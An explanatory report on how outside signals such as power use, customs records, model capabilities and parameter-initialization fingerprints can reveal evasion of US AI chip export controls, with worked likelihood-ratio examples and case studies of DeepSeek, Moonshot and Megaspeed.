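# Detecting evasion of AI chip rules without data from the chips

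## What is chip rule evasion, and what makes an outside sign good evidence of it?

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the A100, H100 and H200 and the newer Blackwell-generation B200 and B300, all designed by the American company Nvidia. Developers of the strongest models run thousands of these chips in data centers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which countries and companies may have the most capable chips, mainly to keep them out of China. Chip rule evasion is any breach of these restrictions.

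A regulator who wants to know where a chip is, or what its owner is doing with it, usually gets no data from the chip itself. The regulator has to rely on what an outsider can observe, such as electricity use, prices, advertisements, purchase records, customs data, and the quality of the AI models that developers release. Any of these can point to evasion, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

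### Three kinds of evasion

Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or an owner that the rules forbid. If the chip crosses a border on the way, the diversion is smuggling. The largest indictment in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China, but explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers arrived there.

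Other breaches involve no movement at all. A built-in limit is a restriction that a chip enforces on itself, such as a speed cap or a licence that expires, and someone who removes or disables it has made an unlocked chip. That chip may never leave the rack where its lawful owner installed it. (A modified chip is something else: a chip or card whose hardware someone has altered, for example by adding memory. Doing so may break no rule.)

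The remaining kind is forbidden use, in which the owner holds the chip lawfully, in a permitted place and with its limits intact, but somebody uses it in a way the rules forbid. Renting a large block of computing power to a Chinese company without a licence has been an example since November 2026. The kinds can overlap, since a smuggler may also unlock the chips. Nearly all the public evidence concerns diversion to China, and much of it depends on a chip changing hands or crossing a border, neither of which happens when an owner unlocks a chip in place.

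Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many dense 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, meaning low-precision calculations that don't skip zeros. By this measure, 400 of the older A100s equal 126 H100e, and 50,000 chips, four-fifths of them B200s, equal about 111,000 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, so two stocks of hardware with the same H100e may suit different jobs.

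### Why regulators lack telemetry

Telemetry is data that a device sends about its location, state or use. Most AI chips send none to any government. In November 2026, official tracking was still only a proposal in the United States. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, lists it among the ideas in bills before the Senate.

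A built-in limit does not fill this gap. A chip that checks its own licence needs no outside connection, which suits owners who keep their machines off the public internet. But this also means that no message is sent when someone defeats the check and the chip runs faster or longer than it should. If the chip needed regular permission from a remote server, the server's log would show when the requests stopped, but they would also stop if the owner had scrapped or unplugged the chip.

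Export law produces records. A seller knows its first customer, and a licence application names a destination. Fewer records exist once the buyer resells, leases or re-exports the hardware, and diversion mostly happens in those later steps.

### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

Whether an observation counts as a sign of evasion depends on what the rules forbade at the time, and the rules have changed considerably. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued the first broad set on 7 October 2022. It restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. The bureau tightened and widened those controls on 17 October 2023, which Epoch AI notes also increased the incentive to smuggle.

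An investigator who finds H20s in a Chinese server room learns very little about evasion without knowing when the chips were shipped. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, to stay within the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence for it. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-off, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary on the chip trade. In July 2025 the department said it would grant the licences. A shipment of H20s to Shanghai therefore needed no licence in March 2025, needed one in May, and had good prospects of getting one in August.

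By August, the obstacle was the Chinese government. It told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making the chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to China, but by the middle of May 2026 Chinese companies had not bought any because their government would not let them. Because of these restrictions, low lawful sales are a poor measure of how much Chinese companies want Nvidia hardware. And an importer who conceals a server may be hiding it from Chinese officials and may not have broken any American rule.

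The Commerce Department never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, and announced that May that it would not do so.

Until late 2026 none of these measures stopped a Chinese company from renting computing capacity. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley Rein attributes this to advice the Bureau of Industry and Security gave in January 2009 and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the export regulations. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told the news agency AFP that Nvidia chips could sit in the Malaysian region of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in" (AFP explainer, published by China Money Network as *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026).

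The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, narrowed that freedom. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt.

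*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one data center or across several that operate as a linked whole. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 based on Nvidia's published speed, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule also covers later changes of use, such as when a data center that bought its chips for local customers takes on a large Chinese customer. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

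The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are excluded if the exporter reports the transactions. The bureau says it requires the licence because the risk of diversion in those five countries is higher than normal.

The rule produces paperwork rather than data from the chips. Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, but these businesses could lose a sale if they investigate too thoroughly. The rule also changes when a very common observation, a Chinese lab using Nvidia chips it does not own, is a sign of a violation. In April 2026, Epoch AI described such rental as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions lists. Now, rental without a licence can be forbidden above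 the threshold and remain lawful below it. The legal status of past deployments is not entirely settled either, because Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about it contestable.

### Whether, who and how much

Debates about chip smuggling often conflate three questions: whether evasion happens, who is doing it (or where), and how much of it there is. Evidence that settles one question can be nearly useless for the others.

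A few well-documented cases are enough to show that evasion happens. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. This showed that a market existed, but not which companies abroad had passed the chips on, and Epoch AI says the article was vague about total volumes.

Identifying an evader requires evidence tied to a name, an address or a shipment. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users. These routes include purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. A regulator can act on such findings, but even a good list of routes doesn't show how many chips reach Chinese users in total.

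The amount of evasion is hardest to establish because it includes undetected cases. The detection rate is the share of all evasion that comes to public or official notice. The true total is twice the known total if that rate is 50%, and ten times the known total if it is 10%. Uncertainty about the detection rate is a large part of why Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

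Evidence that a developer used a restricted chip does not by itself show that anyone broke a rule. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from export to China, in Chinese AI models. Lian Jye Su, a chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese developers still train on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, and that the chips may have been smuggled in or may sit in overseas facilities that the developers reach remotely.

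### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A signal here means an outside observation that is more likely if evasion is happening than if it is not. Even weak evidence meets this definition. We can calculate how much a signal should change someone's opinion, as shown in the following example, in which all the figures are invented.

Suppose a regulator watches 1,000 data centers, of which 20 are evading a chip rule. The share of evaders before anyone considers a signal is the base rate, here 2%. Suppose also that a signal, such as a power draw too large for the chips the site has declared, appears at 80% of the evading sites and 10% of the others.

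| | Evading | Not evading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Signal absent | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The signal flags 114 sites, of which 16, or 14%, are guilty. The other 98 are false positives, meaning honest sites that show the signal anyway. They are only 10% of the honest sites, but there are so many honest sites that this 10% outnumbers all the evaders by almost five to one. A 10% false positive rate therefore doesn't mean that a flagged site is 90% likely to be guilty.

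The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the signal in one number. It is how many times more likely the signal is under evasion than under an innocent explanation, so here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. It acts on the odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds of guilt start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 49, which is a probability of 8/57, the same 14%.

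The result of this formula depends on the base rate as much as on the signal. If 200 of the 1,000 sites were evading, the same signal would flag 160 guilty sites and 80 honest ones, so a flagged site would be guilty two times in three. With only 2 evaders, the chance that a flagged site was guilty would fall below 2%. When the Bureau of Industry and Security singles out five countries as unusually risky, it is in effect judging that their base rates are higher, so the same odd shipment deserves more suspicion there than elsewhere. For real data centers, though, the base rate is a guess, and two analysts who agree about every signal can still disagree about a site if they started from different guesses.

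A weak sign of evasion can be useful if following it up takes little work. When only 14 percent of flagged sites are evading the rules, a flag is a poor basis for sanctions but a decent reason to visit. Inspectors who went to the 114 flagged sites would catch 16 of the 20 evaders with about a ninth of the work of visiting every site.

Combining signals can also strengthen the evidence. Suppose a second signal, independent of the first, is also present at 80% of evaders and 10% of honest sites. About 13 of the 16 guilty sites already flagged will show it, as will about 10 of the 98 honest ones. This raises the odds of guilt from 8:49 to 64:49, and the probability to about 57%. A third such signal would raise it to 91%.

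That calculation depends entirely on the two signals being independent. This means that, among honest sites, those with one signal are no more likely than the rest to show the other, and the same is true among evaders. If the second signal instead largely repeats the first, appearing at all 16 guilty flagged sites and at 95 of the 98 honest ones, the probability rises only from 14.0% to 14.4%. This happens whenever one innocent cause produces both signals. For example, a company building a new hall may have bought servers it cannot yet house and signed for electricity it does not yet need, and the two together are hardly more suspicious than either alone. It also happens when several news outlets repeat a single investigation. Epoch AI had a version of this problem in its own data, because some of the chips that the *Financial Times* traced on the Chinese black market in 2025 may be the same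 chips that appear in the Supermicro indictment, and the available facts are not enough to tell how many.

Some signals are rare but strong evidence of evasion. For example, a photograph of a controlled server, with a legible serial number, in a building where it cannot legally be might appear at 5% of evaders and at one honest site in 10,000. Its likelihood ratio would be 500, enough by itself to raise the probability of evasion from 2% to 91%. But 19 out of 20 evaders would not show this signal, so its absence barely lowers the probability. The common signal in the main example is better for clearing sites, because only 4 of the 886 sites where it does not appear are evading.

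When honest sites can also show a signal, an estimate of the number of evaders depends heavily on how often they show it. Suppose the regulator sees 114 flagged sites and knows that 80% of evaders and 10% of honest sites show the signal. With no evaders, 100 sites would be expected to show it, and each evader adds 0.7 to that number, so the 14 extra flags imply 20 evaders. But if the rate among honest sites is really 9%, the same 114 flags imply about 34 evaders, and if it is 11%, about 6. An error of one percentage point in a rate that nobody has measured well can therefore raise or cut the estimate by about 70%. The count alone is also weak evidence that any evasion exists, because with no evaders it would still vary by chance, typically by 9 or 10 either way, and 114 would not be very surprising.

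### Delay, innocent explanations and concealment

Three practical tests apply to every signal in addition to its likelihood ratio. One is how late the signal arrives. A late signal is less useful because chips lose value quickly, and a developer who has finished training a model on smuggled chips keeps the model whatever happens to the chips.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, shows how long the lag can be. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, carried by ABC News, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025; in June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected its sites. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for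 lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the department did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, until November 2026. Most of the visible delay came after the authorities were suspicious. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and better outside signals would not have fixed that. In other cases, only officials can see the signal during the lag. Epoch AI points to a long gap between the government's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company and the indictment that made the matter public.

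Analysts need to list each innocent explanation for a sign, because these explanations determine how often honest sites show it. According to the Supermicro indictment, the front company had no capacity to store or use the large quantities of servers it was buying. That is suspicious, but an outsider would see the same thing if a firm were waiting for a building to be finished or keeping stock for lawful resale. Later evidence can help distinguish these explanations. A firm that is waiting for a building will eventually have one, with a power connection and cooling plant to match the servers. If no such building appears within a year, the likelihood ratio for evasion rises.

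An outside sign can also come from an offence other than chip rule evasion. Singapore investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. A false declaration is an offence in Singapore wherever the servers end up, so counting every irregular customs form as a smuggled American chip will overstate the smuggling.

Evaders can suppress a signal or fake its absence, and they have most reason to do so when they know an investigator relies on it. In the invented example, if half of the evaders who would have shown the signal learn to hide it, it appears at 40% of evading sites instead of 80%. Only 8 of the 106 flagged sites are then evaders, so the chance that a flagged site is guilty drops from 14% to under 8%. People can also fake the presence of a signal. A vendor who advertises chips he does not have, in order to collect deposits,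 makes the black market look larger than it is.

Some signals cost more to hide than others. Setting up a shell company or falsifying an end-user form is cheap, but a black-market dealer who stops advertising loses customers. Epoch AI notes that dealers in China are fairly visible for this reason, and that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. Purchases that a user arranges directly, without a dealer, are harder to see.

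Some evaders may have a government's help. *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that China's Ministry of State Security has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies get chips that Washington bars them from buying, through a team that answers directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. A private smuggler can forge a document, but only a government can take a country's procurement notices offline or stop the publication of its customs statistics. Kondi's routes rely partly on Chinese government records, which will remain useful only as long as Beijing leaves them open.

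## What does an unexpectedly strong AI model reveal about the chips behind it?

Chinese developers let anyone download many of their strongest AI models, so outsiders can study them without waiting for customs data. To infer chip smuggling from a strong model, analysts usually estimate from its abilities how much computation its training took, work out how many chips could have done it, and compare that number with the chips the developer could lawfully use. If the developer had too few lawful chips, that is a reason to suspect evasion.

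The arithmetic in this argument is fairly reliable, but the steps before and after it are weak. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, and nobody outside a Chinese company knows exactly which chips it can legally access.

### From abilities to a number of chips

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard approximation gives the computation in its main training run:

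training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and then correcting the parameters takes about four more.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the model, so estimates of training compute should count only the active parameters. LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion on an average token. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, calculates from Meituan's figure of 35 trillion training tokens that training LongCat took about 1.0×10²⁵ operations. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure 33 times as high. Cunningham trusts the 10²⁵ estimate only to an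 order of magnitude, since the calculation leaves out some of the operations.

The number of chips follows from the time the developer had:

chips = training operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

A chip's useful speed is well below its rated speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Analysts often assume it runs at about a third of its rated speed.

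The best-known test of this arithmetic is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and which performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 37×10⁹ × 14.8×10¹² = 3.3×10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each chip therefore had to average about 3.3×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth in 8-bit, both quite ordinary fractions.

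DeepSeek said it used 2,048 of these chips, which would have taken about 57 days. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers lawfully bought about 116,000 H800s in the year before Washington restricted them in October 2023. V3 therefore needed less than 2% of a lawful supply, and surprising as the model was, it gave no reason to suspect smuggling. (The check would not expose every lie, though. A lab that trained on forbidden H100s could report the same hours on H800s, because the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed.)

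When a developer keeps its token count or parameter count secret, the analyst has to guess. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, activates 104 billion parameters per token, but Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used for training. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat, and estimates roughly 2.4×10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the bare rule gives. Twice as much text would double the estimate. Western commentators have called K3 a frontier-class model, but the estimate is about a quarter of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order and a common shorthand for frontier training. An analyst who relied on K3's reputation would probably have guessed too high.

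### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

Much of the surprise over V3 was about its cost. The chip hours reported for its final training run cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, but some readers took this for the price of the whole project. Cunningham thinks a final run may account for a fifth or less of the computation in a model programme, which also includes experiments and smaller trial models. Even five times V3's hours would need only about 1,600 chips running all year.

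Estimates of DeepSeek's total stock were far higher than 2,048 chips. The chip analyst Dylan Patel's best guess was more than 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. If he was right, V3's final run used about 0.6% of the computing time that stock could supply in a year. A company with either 2,048 chips or 50,000 could have trained V3, so the model's quality doesn't show how many DeepSeek had.

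Even 50,000 Hopper chips would not show evasion, because the Hopper generation includes the H800 and H20, which Nvidia sold lawfully in China, as well as the H100, which it could not sell there. DeepSeek also had older hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs the hedge fund High-Flyer. 暗涌Waves' interview with him, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), describes a supercomputer with about 10,000 A100s, which Chinese companies could buy freely until October 2022. At a third of their rated 16-bit speed, those A100s could have done V3's 3.3×10²⁴ operations in about five weeks. This estimate is theoretical, because DeepSeek reduced the computation with 8-bit methods that need newer chips.

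Later, more serious allegations concern Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to ship to China. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), unnamed sources described a scheme in which data centers in permitted countries installed the chips and server companies inspected them, after which the machines were dismantled and shipped to China. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in *DeepSeek accused of using smuggled NVIDIA chips* called this "farfetched" and said the company had seen no substantiation.

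In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official backed the central claim, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, that the chips were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia, and that the company would probably remove technical signs of American hardware. The official would not say how the government knew. Outsiders could not check either account, and both may have the same origin.

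Help from Nvidia may be a more innocent explanation of DeepSeek's efficiency. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reported on a letter from Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's documents showed the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance. With the chip designer's help, a lab can get more out of lawful chips than an outsider would expect.

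DeepSeek released a preview of the new model, V4, in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. In July, a transcript circulated online of what Liang had supposedly told investors in a private meeting. Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified it, though people familiar with the matter said Liang suspended a fundraising round partly because he was frustrated by the online reports. In the transcript, Liang puts DeepSeek's allocation of Huawei accelerators at roughly 16,000, which he equates to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips.

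Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference (running a finished model to answer users). For training large models, he estimates that one GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip, does the work of eight to ten Ascends, so the Huawei fleet would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. In his view the fleet could plausibly handle DeepSeek's users and much of its later training, but this does not establish that V4's main training run used Huawei chips. The transcript also covers only part of DeepSeek's hardware. Chinese media reported that Liang spoke of relying on Nvidia chips too, but the reported parts of the transcript do not show how many DeepSeek had or where they were.

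### How better methods weaken the inference

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. In an invented example, an American lab trains a model with 5×10²⁶ operations, and six months later a Chinese lab trains an equally good one in 90 days on chips that each do 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Each chip contributes about 3.1×10²¹ operations over the run. Six months of progress divides the required computation by √3, or about 1.7, if efficiency triples every year, and by √10, or about 3.2, if it rises tenfold every year.

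| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed | H100s for 90 days | Share of a lawful stock of 1.2 million H100e | Compared with all H800s lawfully sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0×10²⁶ | 161,000 | 13% | 138% |
| Threefold | 2.9×10²⁶ | 93,000 | 8% | 80% |
| Tenfold | 1.6×10²⁶ | 51,000 | 4% | 44% |

The 1.2 million figure is a conservative estimate of the chips lawfully in China. ChinaTalk estimates over 460,000 H100e of lawful foreign chips and about 904,000 H100e of domestic ones, a total of nearly 1.4 million. None of the three results looks suspicious against a national stock of either size.

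But no single developer controls the national stock. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) points out that dozens of Chinese developers share the domestic chips and use many of them for inference. The last column makes the opposite assumption, that a lab could train only on H800s. The lab would have needed more H800s than Nvidia ever lawfully sold in China if efficiency had not improved, and under half of those sold if it had improved tenfold, which is still a lot for one company but no longer impossible. Training for 180 days instead of 90 would halve every number.

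Estimating the chips behind a model from its performance depends on how fast training efficiency improves, a rate that outsiders cannot measure well and that may be changing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR analysed figures that OpenAI had published about its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and METR calculated that it had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Some of the acceleration may reflect more computing power rather than better methods, and OpenAI's discoveries do not automatically reach its Chinese competitors. Still, anyone who assumes that efficiency triples yearly because it did so a few years ago could overestimate how many chips a new model needed.

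The gap between Chinese and American models is also shorter than six months on some measures. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A shorter gap leaves less time for progress to reduce the number of chips needed. In the invented example, a lab that caught up in three months would need about 122,000 H100s with threefold yearly progress and 90,000 with tenfold.

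A company's lag evidently depends on much besides its hardware, so the size of a Chinese model's lag is not necessarily grounds for suspicion. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, even though no export rule limits how many chips Amazon can have. The lag also depends on the test, since Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

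### Lawful chips and borrowed abilities

ChinaTalk's lawful foreign total includes the H800s, about 198,000 A100s and 1.5 million H20s, all of which remain lawful to use after the rules change. The H20s make up nearly half the total measured in H100 equivalents, but they compute slowly, so they are better suited to inference than training. But by Cunningham's estimate, a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take only about 7,700 H100-class chips for 90 days, equal to 7% of the H800s that China bought. Moonshot could have trained K3 lawfully in China if it had enough H800s.

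Domestic chips are a weaker explanation for most strong models so far. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) similarly concludes that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models.

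LongCat is an exception. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Cunningham finds this technically feasible, estimating that the final run would have taken about 33 days. LongCat performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for a run the size of K3's, or from 33 to 146 days depending on breakdowns and efficiency. As Huawei delivers more of these chips, a strong Chinese model will become weaker evidence that its developer used foreign chips.

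Chinese-branded chips can also involve evasion. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei's Ascend 910B after the controls began, and shipped them to Huawei shell companies. TSMC says it complied with the rules. An analyst who counts all Chinese-branded chips as lawful may therefore overstate the lawful stock.

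Rented computing abroad is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies can access the equivalent of about 1.03 million H100 chips this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), much of it modern hardware in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use it for large training runs because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection seems weak, because the chips that need to exchange data constantly can all be in one building in Malaysia while the engineers work from Beijing. Restrictions on sending Chinese data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

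The legal status of chips owned abroad can also be unclear. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that US officials worried about a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies acquire Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. The November 2026 rule on remote access came after developers had trained nearly all the models discussed here.

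A developer can also save computation by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The stronger model's developer has already done much of the necessary training on its own lawful chips, so the new model can score higher than an analyst would expect from its own training computation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation may break an American company's terms of service, but it does not breach a chip rule.

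Sources disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, the quality of these models is poor evidence of a large hidden stock of chips. The official who told Reuters in February that DeepSeek used Blackwells also said its model had probably relied on distillation. Both allegations can be true, but the more distillation contributed, the fewer chips DeepSeek needed.

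Some surprises may come from false reports. A lab with smuggled chips has a reason to understate its hardware, and a lab without them may understate its costs to impress investors. True claims about Chinese chips can also mislead. Huawei announced support for V4, and Reuters later reported that its Ascend chips had done some of the training, but Cunningham points out that neither claim established which stage of training the chips were used for.

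Two of these alternatives, rental and distillation, may soon become harder to use. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American AI companies are clamping down on practices that Chinese developers have long relied on. If both decline and Chinese models still keep pace, smuggling will become a more likely explanation, as will domestic chips and better methods.

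### Traces of hardware in a released model

A released model's files can reveal more about the chips behind it than its abilities do. The Blackwell "fingerprints" that made headlines in November 2026 come from *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study by Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue.

Before training begins, software fills a model's parameters with numbers that look random but depend entirely on a starting number called the seed. A chip divides this work among many parallel threads, and the number of threads determines where each value goes. For a large model, Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, lists 270,336 threads on an H100, H200 or H800, 303,104 on a B200 or B300, and 311,296 on a GB200 or GB300. Training then changes most of the parameters,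 but traces of the starting values survive, especially in parameters for tokens that never appeared in the training text. The researchers tried different seeds and thread counts until one combination reproduced the traces, then tested it on parameters they had left out of the search.

Six models matched Blackwell: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper. A search of about 6 trillion combinations would produce some matches by luck, but Unemployment Labs expected the best of these to reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their chips.

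This is strong evidence about the type of chip that created the starting values. AMD's MI300X, which also needs a licence for China, can produce the same pattern in an unusual configuration. For V4-Flash, the researchers ruled this out by checking 377 values on which the two makers' chips differ. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. They consider AMD very unlikely for the other five models. A lab could also create the starting values on one machine and train on another, although it would have little reason to unless it was hiding something.

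The fingerprint doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. A lab that smuggled Blackwells into China would leave the same trace as one that rented them in Malaysia, so the fingerprint gives almost no evidence for smuggling over rental (a likelihood ratio of about 1). For DeepSeek, it supports the official's statement that V4 involved Blackwells but not the statement that they were in Inner Mongolia, and the legal case depends on where they were. The method also can't tell an H800 from an H100 or H200, so it could not have detected most of the chips smuggled in 2023 and 2024, which were Hoppers.

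K3's fingerprint revealed the use of Blackwells, which an analyst would have had no reason to suspect from the model's abilities. A modest number of H800s could have supplied the estimated training computation. The argument from abilities is also weak for K3.1-Pro, which starts from the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training. If so, Moonshot reached its three-month lag without a new main training run.

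Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of each run, using the six-times rule and assuming that chips achieve 35% of their rated speed. Its best estimates are 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for V4-Pro and 2,000 to 3,000 for K3, each for two to three months, though the full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000. At Cunningham's training ratio, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could in theory have done V4-Pro's main run in roughly two to five months. The size of the run therefore doesn't rule out Huawei chips, and the fingerprint is much better evidence against them.

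Developers sometimes disclose their hardware in papers, code or model descriptions. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) presented public evidence in *Whack-a-Chip* that leading Chinese labs, notably Tencent, were using restricted chips and finding ways around the controls. Such disclosures are voluntary, however. Hugging Face audited the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform and found no public sign of the training chips for over 40% of them (*AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, 2026).

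Fingerprints may become rarer too. The official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips, and the company evidently missed this one, probably because nobody had yet published a way to read it. Now that the method is public, a lab can defeat it with almost no extra effort by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor or an older chip. A developer can also keep its model's files private.

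### When no surprising model appears

A year without surprisingly strong models is weak evidence of compliance, because evaders may not train such models or may not publish them. A company can use smuggled chips for inference, which produces no new model. ChinaTalk suggests that some Chinese companies did this after Washington restricted the H20 in 2025 and they needed other inference hardware. Other smuggled chips may go to failed experiments, military projects or hundreds of small buyers who could never train a leading model.

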